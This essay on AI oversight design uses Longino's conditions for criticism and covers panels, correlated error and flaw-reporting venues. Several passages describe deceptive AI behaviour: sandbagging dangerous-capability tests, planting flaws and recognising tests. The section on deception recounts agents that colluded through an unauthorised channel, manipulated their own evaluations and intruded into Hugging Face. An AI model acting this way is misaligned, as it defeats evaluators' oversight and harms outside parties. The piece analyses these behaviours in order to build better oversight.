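# Community Validation in AI Oversight: Using Longino's Conditions for Criticism as Design Criteria

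## Longino's account of criticism and the problem of overseeing AI

Community validation means accepting a claim because it has survived organised criticism by many people or groups, rather than because one expert vouches for it. The American philosopher Helen Longino described in detail how this works in science, chiefly in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). She holds that scientific claims become objective through criticism within a community, and she names four conditions that make such criticism effective. Her examples come from biology and physics, but her account is relevant to AI because the people who have to judge AI systems face a version of the problem she began with.

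A developer deciding whether a new model is safe to release might have evidence from tests of the model's knowledge of biology, attempts to break into a copy of the company's network, measurements of activity inside the model and complaints from testers in several languages. Nobody is expert in all of that. *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), Longino's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, last revised in January 2025, describes an earlier example of the same situation in science. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig pointed out that in large particle physics experiments each specialist must take the other specialists' results on trust, so no single participant fully understands the evidence for the final measurement. Hardwig considered two answers to the question of who then knows the result, and liked neither. One is that the group knows it and no member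 does. The other is that each member knows it vicariously, without having the evidence.

A further problem with AI is that the work under review may be beyond the reviewers even when they divide it up. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people judge AI work they could not reliably judge unaided. The field wants such methods because, as *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) explains, common training methods rely on human feedback and stop working on tasks that people cannot evaluate directly. The paper proposes that people judge a critique of the work, or a critique of that critique, on the theory that each step up is easier to judge than the one below.

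Red teaming, by contrast, means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its faults. In public red teaming, people outside the developer take part. A red team might try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, or hide instructions in a web page to see whether an AI agent follows them.

Both activities produce evidence, but a person still has to decide what it shows. Longino's argument begins with the problem that an expert who decides alone relies on assumptions the expert may never have noticed.

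### Why data need assumptions

Longino starts from underdetermination, the idea that data never settle by themselves which hypothesis is right. Philosophers use the word for several problems. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science* (2004), Longino is concerned with a gap in meaning between the statements that describe data and the statements that express hypotheses. For example, the data might be correlations while the hypothesis asserts a cause, or the data might be signals in a detector while the hypothesis is about particles. Because the two kinds of statement differ in content, no one can infer the hypothesis from the data by logic alone.

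Longino argues that background assumptions fill the gap between data and hypothesis. A background assumption is a belief, often unstated, that makes a piece of data count as evidence for a hypothesis. In one of her examples, researchers find that exposure to a hormone, or its secretion, is correlated with some behaviour. This is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour if one assumes that hormone secretions have a causal or regulating role in the processes where they occur. A scientist who thinks the secretion is a by-product or effect of the process can accept all the data and still see no evidence for the causal claim.

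The scientists can often test the assumption, and they should. But interpreting the new data will require further assumptions, about the instruments or about what counts as the same behaviour in two animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, following the chain of justification far enough leads to assumptions for which no evidence is available. People hold them anyway, because inquiry cannot start without them.

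Social values can also enter here, without anyone falsifying a result, when an assumption that suits the researchers seems too obvious to mention. Longino observes that scientists mostly rely on such assumptions without stating them. More care from individual scientists therefore does little to help, because it is hard to check a belief one does not know one is using.

Longino thinks only criticism can keep the assumptions from being arbitrary, because there is no higher authority to appeal to and no view from outside every perspective. The criticism has to come from people who do not share an assumption and can therefore see that it is one. Longino (1992), in *Taking Gender Seriously in Philosophy of Science*, says that such criticism should come from as many points of view as are available. She calls criticism transformative when it can change what a community believes, assumes or aims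 at.

Longino's account still requires evidence. Wray (1999), in *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology*, places her between two older positions. The positivists thought that the form of the sentences alone determined whether an observation confirmed a hypothesis, which left no room for assumptions. The holists, including Thomas Kuhn, thought that a theory shapes the observations used to test it, which makes it hard to see how evidence could ever change anyone's mind. Longino holds that one can state the data, the hypothesis and the assumption connecting them independently of each other, and then argue about the assumption. She calls this view contextual empiricism, and it is still empiricism because observation and experiment remain the grounds that are hardest to overturn.

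The argument also applies to AI evaluations, the tests people use to judge what a system can do or whether it is safe, although Longino does not make this application herself. If testers send a model 1,000 requests for help with a dangerous pathogen and it refuses 990 of them, the refusal rate is the datum, and the hypothesis is that the model will rarely help a real attacker. Inferring the hypothesis from the datum requires assuming that real attackers ask in roughly the way the testers did, and that the model behaves in use as it does under test. A critic who thinks that attackers split a project into fifty innocent-looking questions can accept all 990 refusals and still consider them nearly irrelevant. Running another 1,000 requests of the same kind would not resolve the dispute, because it is not about sample size.

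Longino holds that a community must drop an assumption only when it conflicts with agreed data or with the community's values, goals or other assumptions. If a critic shows only that the assumption lacks firm support, members may keep it, provided they acknowledge that it could be otherwise and give up any excess confidence that rested on it. The testers could therefore go on using their 1,000 requests, but they would have to report the narrower result that the model refuses direct requests.

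### The four conditions

Scientists already criticise one another, for example in peer review, but Longino does not think this is enough. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), she writes that "not just any form of interaction will do". If discussion only spreads one person's preferences to everybody else, the result is as subjective as before, though more people now share it. Her four conditions describe what a community needs for its members to act as real checks on each other. They appear in the 1990 book and again, with a changed fourth condition, in the 2002 book. The remarks below about AI evaluation extend her conditions and are not part of them.

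The condition of public venues requires publicly recognised forums, such as a journal's letters page or the questions after a conference talk, where people can criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. For an AI evaluation, people outside the developer would need a known place to dispute a test result and enough detail about the test to do so. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) makes a similar demand on political grounds when it asks regulators to provide venues where "diverse stakeholders can meaningfully deliberate and contest decisions".

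Uptake means that the community's beliefs or practices change over time in response to criticism. Tolerating dissent is not enough. In her encyclopedia entry, Longino requires the distribution of belief in the community to shift in a way that is sensitive to the arguments people are making, so no particular critic has to win. An AI evaluation would meet the condition if one could point to tests, thresholds or release decisions that changed because of criticism.

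Public standards are the shared criteria by which a community assesses theories, hypotheses and practices, and anyone may apply them, including people who do not accept them all. In the 1996 paper, they oblige members to attend to criticism that bears on the community's aims and excuse them from attending to criticism that does not. Longino includes among them the goals of research, rules of method, ethical guidelines and background assumptions. The standards are open to criticism too, though not all at once, since questioning some requires holding others steady. In an AI evaluation, the condition would require the developer to publish, before the results come in, what counts as a failure and how serious a failure has to be to delay a release.

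Longino called the last condition "equality of intellectual authority" in 1990 and "tempered equality" in 2002. Every perspective starts with standing to criticise, but can lose it by failing to engage with criticism. The new name makes it clearer that a crank does not get the same say as a specialist. Longino had already written in 1996 that she meant to impose "duties of inclusion", not to grant everyone equal authority on every matter regardless of training or past record. She also wrote that a consensus must not result from political or economic power. This requirement matters most in AI, where the company that built a model usually controls access to it, pays many of its testers and decides whether to release it. In an evaluation, the condition would require that a nurse's report of dangerous medical advice be judged on its merits, and the developer's own engineers could lose their standing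 if they ignored it.

A community can meet these conditions to a greater or lesser degree. In the 1992 paper, Longino treats this degree as a measure of the community's objectivity, which she also calls its epistemic reliability. This makes the conditions usable as design criteria, because one can identify which condition a testing programme meets least well and start there. An all-or-nothing definition would not allow this. Whether such a community's verdicts are also true is a separate and disputed question.

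Longino concedes a weakness in her account that is serious for AI. Criticism inside a community removes the assumptions that only some members hold. Members don't notice an assumption they all share, and it may even gain credibility because it has apparently survived demanding criticism. Her remedy is criticism from other communities. She admits that the right community may be too far away in space or time, so any acceptance of a background assumption is provisional. She therefore distinguishes a narrow sense of justification, which is surviving criticism from every perspective available within the community, from a broad sense that includes the perspectives outside it. An AI company with a large and argumentative safety team might do well in the narrow sense but poorly in the broad sense if everyone on the team trained at the same three or four laboratories.

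### Criticism is not a vote

Longino's account is about groups whose members argue with each other. People often use "the crowd" both for such groups and for groups whose answers somebody adds up. Longino's encyclopedia entry contrasts her account with a view she attributes to philosophers such as Larry Laudan and Alvin Goldman. On that view, public knowledge is simply the sum of many individuals' sound judgments, so the members of a scientific community need never speak to one another.

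Adding up answers can work very well when judges make independent mistakes. If five such judges each reach the right verdict in 80 per cent of cases, a majority of them will be right about 94 per cent of the time. But if all five rely on the same assumption and go wrong in exactly the cases where it fails, the majority is right 80 per cent of the time, no better than any one of them. This tendency of several judges to be wrong on the same cases is called correlated error. Counting verdicts cannot reveal it, because a unanimous wrong verdict looks just like a unanimous right one, but an argument might if one of the five, or somebody else, asks what the verdict rests on.

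Judges can come to share an error without anyone intending it. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority (2026)* reports a small trial of AI-assisted peer review, with one submission and four human supervisors. In one arm, every supervisor received the same AI-generated critique, and the paper lists as a limitation that the critique may have introduced biases that their judgments share. The four supervisors' sign-offs are therefore hard to count as four independent checks.

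A vote is also most informative when the voters have not influenced each other, whereas criticism consists of influence. Work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, gives some theoretical reason to worry about this influence. Zollman modelled scientific communities as networks and found that a community whose members each communicated with only two neighbours was more likely to settle on the correct hypothesis than one in which everyone communicated with everyone. The fully connected community sometimes agreed on the wrong answer and could not leave it. The sparse network was slower to agree, so its members considered the alternatives for longer. Later work by Sarita Rosenstock, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner weakened the result by showing that the effect disappears in larger networks, or when one hypothesis is clearly better than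 the other.

It is unclear how much this weakens Longino's account, because the members of such a network share results and adjust their beliefs but never criticize each other's choice of experiment. Still, it seems sensible, and takes little effort, to have reviewers write down their own verdicts before they see anyone else's and then argue about them. Writing the verdicts first preserves whatever independence the reviewers had, and the argument can reveal assumptions that a tally would leave hidden.

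A tally also cannot give a reason that someone is prepared to defend. The philosophers Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Rebecca Kukla, whom the encyclopedia entry also discusses, looked at research by large teams whose members follow different methodological standards. They allow that such differences might cancel out on average, and that this may be adequate if reliability is all one wants, but it leaves nobody who can answer for the result. A regulator who asks why a model passed its evaluation needs more than the fact that seven out of nine reviewers said yes.

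### When the system under study can deceive

In Longino's account, critics look for honest mistakes. The researcher who assumes that hormones regulate behaviour is not trying to deceive anyone, and the hormones being studied cannot. An AI system, however, might produce misleading evidence about itself, a problem her examples do not cover.

Capable deception means that a system causes people to hold false beliefs about itself or its work, skillfully enough that ordinary scrutiny does not detect or correct them. A system might perform badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, or write code with a deliberate flaw that looks like an accident. The definition does not require the system to have feelings or humanlike intentions.

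An incident from July 2026 suggests what the early stages could look like. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes how about 1,200 AI agents were taking part in internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI and were supposed to work in isolation. They found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through it. The agents organised attempts to manipulate their own evaluations, and around 700 of them joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get information about how the evaluation worked. People found out, and OpenAI and the testing organisation METR both published accounts the following month, so the incident falls short of capable deception as defined above. It does show agents trying to influence an evaluation from outside it, which other objects of scientific study,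 such as particles and hormones, don't do.

Science has a mixed record of dealing with dishonest scientists. David Hull, a philosopher of biology, argued in 1988 that no further guarantee against cheating is necessary, because scientists with ruined reputations would lose grants and collaborators. Longino replies in her encyclopedia entry that this deterrent depends on a good chance of detection. She cites Andrew Wakefield, whose 1998 claims of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism stood for twelve years before they were debunked. The deterrent is weaker still for AI systems. Törnberg notes that operators can copy an agent, replace it or run it under a new identity, and any of these makes a bad reputation easy to shed.

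If the system under review has shaped the evidence, every critic in a community validation process works from the same doctored record, and even a lively, inclusive, well-run debate can end in a confident mistake. This would be another case of correlated error, with the system itself as the source. Critics can still expose the background assumption that the model behaves the same way under test as in use, but settling whether it is true takes experiments designed for the purpose.

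### Earlier links between Longino and AI

Few authors have applied Longino's work directly to AI institutions. Törnberg comes closest, in a paper about populations of AI agents that do research and review each other's work. The paper cites both of Longino's books for the importance of public standards and of meaningful response to criticism, and draws on them, along with work in political economy and organisational theory, for seven principles of institutional design. Its subject overlaps with the question of how human communities should judge an AI system, but is not the same.

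*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) makes an earlier link, in discussing the training method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. The paper takes from Longino, and from the philosophers Paul Feyerabend and Sandra Harding, the idea that the blind spots of a viewpoint often become apparent only by contrast with another. It applies Longino's point to reliable knowledge in general, not just to science. This supports using a more varied group of raters. But raters in this kind of training typically work alone, and the developer combines their ratings, so even a very diverse group would produce better combined ratings without yet being a community of critics.

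Most other links to Longino's work are weaker. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) and *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) both list her work in their references, and they are about variety among models or in what models write. That variety matters for finding critics who do not all make the same mistakes, but it does not settle where the critics meet, what standards they argue by, or who has to answer them.

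Törnberg cautions that even in the direct application, principles drawn from human institutions may not work for populations of AI agents. Törnberg proposes to test them by running matched groups of agents under different rules. The case for applying Longino's conditions to evaluation by human communities is somewhat stronger, because the critics are the kind of participant Longino had in mind, although the AI system they are criticising is not.

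## Deciding which judgments a community should make

Organised criticism takes up a lot of people's time, and many questions about an AI system do not need it. A machine can answer some of them, and one qualified expert can answer many others. The questions that remain depend on assumptions that informed people dispute, or on knowledge so scattered that no single expert has all of it.

### Machines, experts and communities

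A proof checker, such as the program Lean, verifies that every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If it accepts the proof, nobody has to ask who wrote it or whether the writer was honest. Overseers could therefore rely on a theorem proved by an AI system much better at mathematics than they are, even if none of them could follow the proof.

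People would still have to decide whether the theorem was the one they wanted. Suppose a developer asks an AI system for a sorting program, with a proof that the program's output is always in ascending order. A program that returns an empty list every time meets that specification. The developer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Adding that requirement takes one line, but nobody knows how to write a formal specification for "this agent will not help anyone do serious harm".

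Passing a test is weaker evidence than a proof, because a test covers only the cases somebody thought to include, and a program may pass by recognising those cases. But it is just as easy to check whether the program passed, and there is no point in having reviewers discuss that. Any discussion should be about what the pass is evidence for.

An expert is a better choice than a community when a question needs judgment but the field has settled ways of answering it, such as whether a chemical procedure would work, whether an attacker can exploit a bug, or whether a dose is dangerous for a child. Eleven reviewers who each spend two days on such a question use 22 working days before any discussion. Some decisions can't wait that long. If a deployed model is leaking passwords, someone has to decide the same day whether to switch it off. Some material, such as a working recipe for a nerve agent,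 should also have very few readers. A good expert may also be more accurate. If eleven independent people are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority will be right about 92 per cent of the time, so an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time is more accurate with a fraction of the work.

It is hard to know that the expert is right 95 per cent of the time. How non-experts can identify experts is itself a research question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* entry notes. Experts are easiest to identify in fields where they regularly find out whether they were right. A radiologist, for example, can learn later which shadows were tumours. But someone who predicts how an AI system will behave once it is more capable than its overseers has had no such feedback, and a long career does little to make up for this.

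Communities are most useful where that kind of record is missing and people disagree about what the evidence means, or where each person holds only a small part of the evidence. In *The Third Way* (2002), the philosopher Philip Kitcher distinguishes two problems that a wider community might solve. The first, which he calls the Millian problem after John Stuart Mill, is that researchers miss the right hypothesis because the people who would have thought of it are absent. His example is the study of primate dominance, which concentrated on aggression among males until women entered the field in significant numbers in the 1970s. They showed, among other things, that apparently subordinate males reproduced quite successfully by making friends with females. The second, the Interest problem, is that the accepted claims are correct but serve only some people's concerns. For instance, biomedical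 research has favoured the diseases of rich countries.

Kitcher was writing about science, but both problems can also occur in AI testing. A team that never considers that attackers might split a project into fifty innocent-looking questions has a Millian problem, and needs critics who think differently about attacks. A team that accurately measures how often a model gives bad medical advice to English speakers, but not to anyone else, has an Interest problem. Adding security specialists won't solve the Interest problem, because the people affected need some influence over what the team tests. Kitcher complains that Longino conflates the two problems, and that she recognizes the danger of letting uninformed people vote but doesn't explain how to avoid it.

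How a question is put to a community also matters. Suppose three reviewers agree that an evaluation supports release if the tests resembled real attacks and the model passed them. One reviewer accepts both points. Another thinks the tests were realistic but the model failed, and the third thinks the model passed but the tests were unrealistic. Each point has majority support, but two of the three reviewers reject release. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this puzzle in 1986 for courts of law, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social epistemology calls the legal version the doctrinal paradox. For AI oversight, it is a reason to ask reviewers about each premise separately. This often leaves the community less to decide, since a machine or one expert may be able to settle whether the model passed, and the community then has to argue only about whether the tests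 were realistic.

### The analogy with scientific progress

The AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger compares scalable oversight with the history of science, in which societies have repeatedly come to accept truths that nobody had known. He suggests asking how they did this and whether AI training could work the same way.

Hubinger describes four mechanisms. First, some ideas solve real problems or predict experiments correctly, while others fail. The AI equivalent is to reward a model when its answer works. Second, researchers judge each other's papers and award status based on those judgments. Hubinger compares this to training a model to satisfy a grader, and he includes debate between AI systems here because they are also trying to win over a judge. Third, people who care about a problem work on it in good faith for years and share what they find, which he thinks produces a great deal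 of progress. Developers might imitate them by letting a model reason at length and then training it on the results. Fourth, markets let investors reward a good idea long before anyone can see it work. The AI version would train models to forecast and reward ideas that change the forecasts.

Hubinger is sceptical about peer review. He thinks whole disciplines have learned to satisfy reviewers by searching their data for interesting results, and he cites the replication crisis, in which researchers repeated published studies and failed to reproduce many of the findings. Longino's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry supports some of this. It describes work by John Ioannidis and collaborators showing that scientists seldom attempt replications and that contradicted results persist in the literature. It also cites a 2013 review by Carole Lee and colleagues, which found that reviewers often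 disagree and that an author's prestige, nationality and gender affect reviewers' judgments.

If Hubinger is right, science has succeeded mostly because of experiments and honest, persistent people. Peer review, the mechanism most like Longino's criticism, contributed less, so the analogy is less encouraging for community validation than it first appears. But his complaint is mainly about people who optimise for their reviewers' approval. Training a model on a community's verdicts would create the same pressure, and the model would learn to produce whatever its critics reward, including their mistakes. The pressure is weaker if the community only decides whether to accept a finished evaluation, although a developer that expects to face the same panel next year will still notice what the panel likes.

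The analogy is weak in other places too. Scientists had much more time than a developer, who might have a few weeks before a release. Alfred Wegener argued for continental drift in the 1910s, and geologists didn't reach agreement until the mid-1960s. We also can't count the truths that science missed, so its methods may look better than they were. Most importantly, Hubinger credits so much progress to the good faith of scientists, and nobody can assume good faith in an AI system whose honesty is in question.

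Overseers have an advantage over scientists because they can give the same model the same task thousands of times from the same starting point, while geologists had only one Earth to study. Overseers can therefore settle more questions by observing outcomes, at least for failures that are safe to provoke. If critics think a test result depends on some detail of the test, the developer can change that detail and run the test again. I expect a community that can demand such experiments to do much better than one that only reads the developer's report.

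### Surviving criticism and being right

Overseers need verdicts that are usually correct, and cases from medicine suggest that meeting Longino's conditions is not enough to ensure this. In *Amending and Defending Critical Contextual Empiricism*, Borgerson (2009) describes cases in medical research where a community appeared to meet all four conditions, but social interests still seriously compromised the results. Borgerson proposes tightening the conditions, for instance by requiring people who present their ideas to disclose competing interests. That may help with the known loopholes, but people will probably find new ones.

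Kitcher proposed a more direct standard in 1993. According to Longino's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, his External Standard counts a change of belief as rational only if the process behind it succeeds at least as often as any other process people have ever used. It is "external" because it does not depend on what any particular community thinks. Applying it to AI oversight would mean comparing the success rates of a panel, a single expert and an automated test, and choosing the one with the highest rate, whatever its social virtues.

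Someone has to know the right answers to calculate a success rate, and oversight is hardest where nobody does. Overseers can partly solve this by scoring reviewers on questions whose answers arrive later, or on seeded faults, which are errors planted deliberately in the material. They must then assume that reviewers who succeed on those questions will also succeed on the others. This is a background assumption in Longino's sense, and critics should challenge it. The external standard therefore still needs criticism, though it gives critics a success rate to argue about.

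By 2002 Kitcher had moved closer to Longino. He conceded that his 1993 book was wrong to suppose science aims at a single complete account of nature. He also argued that Longino is less opposed to reliability than she might seem. On his reading, she thinks science aims at representations that fit the world in the respects that matter for some purpose, as a good map does, and that rules of method are justified because they reliably produce such representations. If he is right, her four conditions are in effect testable hypotheses about what makes a community reliable. A researcher could, for example, give two groups of reviewers the same evaluation with the same planted errors, require only one group to answer its critics, and count the errors each group finds.

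Miriam Solomon doubts that criticism is what makes scientific communities succeed. She argues that scientists often choose theories because of where they trained, whom they admire or which data they collected themselves. She calls these influences decision vectors, to avoid suggesting that they are always harmful. In her account of the dispute over continental drift in *It Isn't The Thought That Counts*, geologists with field experience in the Southern Hemisphere tended to favour drift, while others were impressed by the prestige of a mathematically sophisticated opponent. Neither side weighed the evidence impartially, but the division kept both ideas alive. Arthur Holmes, who supported drift, wrote a standard textbook in 1944 that taught it to the young British researchers who later developed much of plate tectonics.

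Solomon does not think this happens automatically. She argues that in genetics, the biases mostly favored the same view. By the 1950s almost everyone had accepted that DNA was the cell's master molecule, and Barbara McClintock's work on interactions between genes took many years to gain acceptance. Solomon therefore wants administrators to adjust the balance by offering grants and prizes for neglected approaches.

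This is useful advice for anyone funding AI evaluations, because they can follow it without first making every evaluator impartial. A funder could pay one team to look for evidence that a model is safe and another to look for evidence that it is not. But Rolin and Wray (2008), in *Social Empiricism and Science Policy*, object that Solomon asks too little of individuals. They think a scientist whose choice of theory is challenged has a duty to defend it, and that it is not enough for the theory to have had some success. They also object that policymakers cannot identify the many influences Solomon wants them to balance. The first objection seems decisive for oversight. If a reviewer recommends releasing a model, the public is entitled to the reviewer's reasons, even if somebody else's opposite bias cancels the reviewer's own.

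Solomon also has a demanding rule for consensus. As Rolin and Wray report it, consensus is appropriate only when one theory has all the empirical successes available in its field. Suppose a model behaves well in testing, and the two proposed explanations are that its training worked and that it recognises tests. If the second explains some odd result that the first does not, then under Solomon's rule the community should keep both explanations and go on investigating. This need not delay every decision, since a developer can restrict the model's use while the question is open.

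Panels may not resolve disagreements in any case. Solomon studied the consensus conferences that the US National Institutes of Health organised on medical questions. According to Longino's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Solomon found that these conferences tended to take place after researchers had already reached a consensus, and mostly served to communicate it to doctors, insurers and the public. An AI company could easily hold the same kind of event and call it a review.

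Alvin Goldman judges a social practice by how reliably it produces true beliefs, and he has suggested that science needs some dogmatism. This is easier to reconcile with Longino's view if one distinguishes individuals from groups. Rowbottom also seeks to reconcile criticism and dogmatism at the group level, in *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*. Longino's uptake condition applies to the community as a whole, so a few members can hold out. A tester who remains convinced that an AI model has a hidden fault, after colleagues have given up, may be the only person still looking for it. But the tester must still answer criticism and accept other people's data, because in some of the models surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social epistemology, communities whose members distrust evidence from anyone who disagrees with them can split permanently into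 camps.

### The arithmetic of majority judgment

The classic argument that groups are reliable is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785, and it does not involve criticism. If judges reach their verdicts independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, then the majority's accuracy increases with the size of the group and approaches certainty. The following figures show how badly majorities do without these two conditions.

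| Judges | 1 judge | 11 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 70% of the time | 70% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Each right 70% of the time, but all share one reading on half the cases | 70% | 81% | just under 85% |
| Independent, each right 40% of the time | 40% | 25% | 2% |

The first row gives the probability that at least six of the eleven judges are right. In the second row, all the judges share a reading on half of the cases, so the majority is no more accurate there than one judge. On the other half, the judges err independently and the majority is right 92 per cent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.92, or about 81 per cent. Adding judges could raise this to at most 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 1, or 85 per cent, so an expert who is right 86 per cent of the time would be more accurate than any panel of this kind, however large.

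One critic who notices the shared assumption could improve accuracy more than 90 extra judges would. Going from 11 judges to 101 raises the group's accuracy by about four percentage points. If the critic persuades the original 11 to stop relying on the shared reading, and they judge those cases independently with the same individual accuracy, the group's accuracy rises from 81 to 92 per cent. This assumes that the critic succeeds and that the judges do not all adopt the critic's reading instead.

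In the last row, each judge is wrong more often than right, and adding judges makes the verdict less likely to be correct. This can happen when something misleads all the judges in the same direction, as a deceptive AI system might. Reviewers who suspect this is happening should not add more judges.

There is a convenient formula for how much independent opinion a group contains. Let n be the number of judges and r the correlation between any two judges' errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. Averaging n independent scores divides the random variation by n. With correlated scores, the variation that remains is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number of judges is therefore

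n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For 100 judges with a correlation of only 0.1, this comes to 100 divided by 10.9, or about 9.2. Another hundred judges would raise it to about 9.6, and it cannot exceed 10. Once a panel is moderately large, the correlation therefore matters more than the number of judges. Researchers can measure this correlation for both AI and human reviewers.

The formula is exact for averages, such as the mean of several severity ratings, but only approximate for majority votes. Suppose 100 judges, each right 70 per cent of the time, share a single reading on one case in ten and judge the rest independently. Their correlation is 0.1, which the formula equates to about nine independent judges. A majority of nine such judges would be right about 90 per cent of the time, but the majority of the 100 is right about 97 per cent of the time. The result depends on the pattern of shared errors,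 so a panel should check which cases its members get wrong together before relying heavily on a single figure.

### When reviewers share results too early

Judges who begin independently can lose their independence by watching each other. In an information cascade, which Sushil Bikhchandani and colleagues described in 1992, people act one after another, and each can see what the earlier ones did. If the first person acts on misleading information, the second may copy that choice despite having better private information. Later people then see a growing consensus based on very little evidence. A release process has the same structure when managers sign off in sequence and each sees the previous signatures.

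People can also go wrong when they share actual data. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* describes four medical researchers who know how well an old treatment works but are unsure about a new one, which is in fact better. Their initial estimates of the chance that the new treatment is better are 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent. Each uses the treatment they favour, so only two try the new one. Each of these two gets a mildly discouraging result, which is 40 per cent likely if the new treatment is better and 60 per cent likely if it is worse.

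If all four researchers see both results, even the most optimistic one's confidence in the new treatment falls to 46 per cent, and she stops testing it. From then on they all use the old treatment, learn nothing more about the new one, and never discover their mistake. If the optimist had seen only her own result, her confidence would still have been about 56 per cent, and she would have continued testing. Two such unlucky results occur together 16 per cent of the time.

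Bad luck of this kind explains why the fully connected groups in Zollman's simulations went wrong more often than the sparse ones. When members saw only their neighbours' results, a run of misleading data reached few of them, and others kept testing. He also ran every possible network of three to six members 10,000 times each and found the same trade-off between accuracy and speed. Longino's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions that he applies the idea to the hypothesis that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which researchers abandoned and returned to only after a new staining method revealed the bacterium. Zollman implicitly blames dense communication for the early abandonment.

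In those simulations, the better option succeeded 50.1 per cent of the time and the worse one 50 per cent. Distinguishing those rates with reasonable confidence takes around a million trials, compared with about a hundred for rates of 60 and 50 per cent. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with success rates for the better option of up to 70 per cent, groups of 4 to 100 members and as many as 6,000 trials per round. The benefit of sparse communication disappeared when groups were larger, when the options were easier to tell apart, or when researchers collected more data at a time, leaving only the delay. In the abstract of their 2016 preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues call reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation". Zollman (2025) himself now concludes from the wider literature that there is no simple relationship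 between a network's structure and what its members come to believe.

These models alone are not enough to justify the design of an oversight body, but some AI testing does resemble the difficult case. Suppose an AI system fails catastrophically once in every 10,000 uses. A team that runs 1,000 tests has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure. If it announces a clean result and four other teams then drop their own searches, nobody may find the fault before release. If all five teams had run 1,000 tests each, the chance of missing it would have been about 61 per cent, which is still high but much lower. The teams can reduce this risk without secrecy by committing to finish a planned number of tests whatever the others report, and sharing everything afterwards.

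Sharing everything matters because a selection of genuine results can still mislead. James Weatherall and colleagues modelled a propagandist who deceived the public by passing on a biased sample of scientists' real findings (described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social epistemology). A developer that published only the tests its model passed would be doing the same thing.

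### Choosing who decides

The arguments above suggest an order in which to ask questions about any judgment an AI system's overseers have to make. This order is a proposal, and nobody has tried it as a procedure.

1. Can someone specify a right answer precisely enough for a machine to check it? If so, let the machine check it, and have people review the specification.
2. Do experts on this kind of question regularly find out whether they were right, and does one with a good record have all the relevant knowledge? If so, ask that expert.
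3. If not, can critics name a disputed assumption, or a group of people who hold evidence that the experts lack? If so, put that particular point to a community. If nobody can name either, more reviewers will probably add cost without adding much accuracy.
4. Is there reason to think that the reviewers will do better than chance, using evidence that the system under review has not shaped? If there isn't, get better evidence before asking for a verdict.
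5. Can the decision wait, and can the reviewers see the details? If not, an expert should decide provisionally and write down the reasons, so that a community can criticise them later.

A release decision usually involves several kinds of questions. If a developer has tested whether its model can break into a copy of the company's network, it can check the computer's logs to see whether the model reached a protected file. A microbiologist with laboratory experience should judge whether the model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work, and should probably not circulate the answer. If users have complained in six languages about the model's medical advice, no single reviewer is likely to recognise the pattern, so the developer needs people who speak those languages and know how local clinics work. A community should judge whether good behaviour in all these tests predicts good behaviour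 afterwards, because the answer depends on a disputed assumption. But if the model might be able to tell when it is being tested, the community should first decide which experiment to run.

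## Opening places where outsiders can report and criticise

Once overseers have a question worth putting to a community, critics need somewhere to send what they find. Longino's venue condition addresses this need. Scientists have long had journals and conferences, but people who find faults in AI systems have mostly had to improvise ways to report them.

Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, described the two usual options for outsiders who find a flaw in an AI system in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). They could email the developer discreetly and never hear of the flaw again, or they could shame the company on social media. Longpre objected that neither route ensures that anyone fixes the flaw. Both also fall short of Longino's condition. A private email gives other critics nothing to examine. A social media post is public, but attackers can read it as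 soon as the developer can, and it may not contain enough detail for anyone else to reproduce the flaw.

Many flaws also transfer from one AI system to another. A prompt that gets one chatbot to ignore its safety rules may well work on its competitors, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed. In March 2025, Longpre, Ruth Appel and 32 co-authors published proposals for dealing with this. Longpre and Appel summarise them in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

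They want researchers to send a standard flaw report to those who can act on it. The report identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names any policy the flaw violates. If the flaw is in a model's answers, the report should also include how often the bad answer appears, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. For example, a screenshot shows only that a model recommended a dangerous dose once. If 30 of 1,000 attempts produced that answer, the developer knows roughly how common the flaw is and can later check whether a fix worked.

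Developers should run disclosure programmes with a published policy on what testers may do and a form that allows anonymous reports, rather than just an email address. They should also offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to every affected company and, after a delay, to the public.

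### Who may submit, and what they can see

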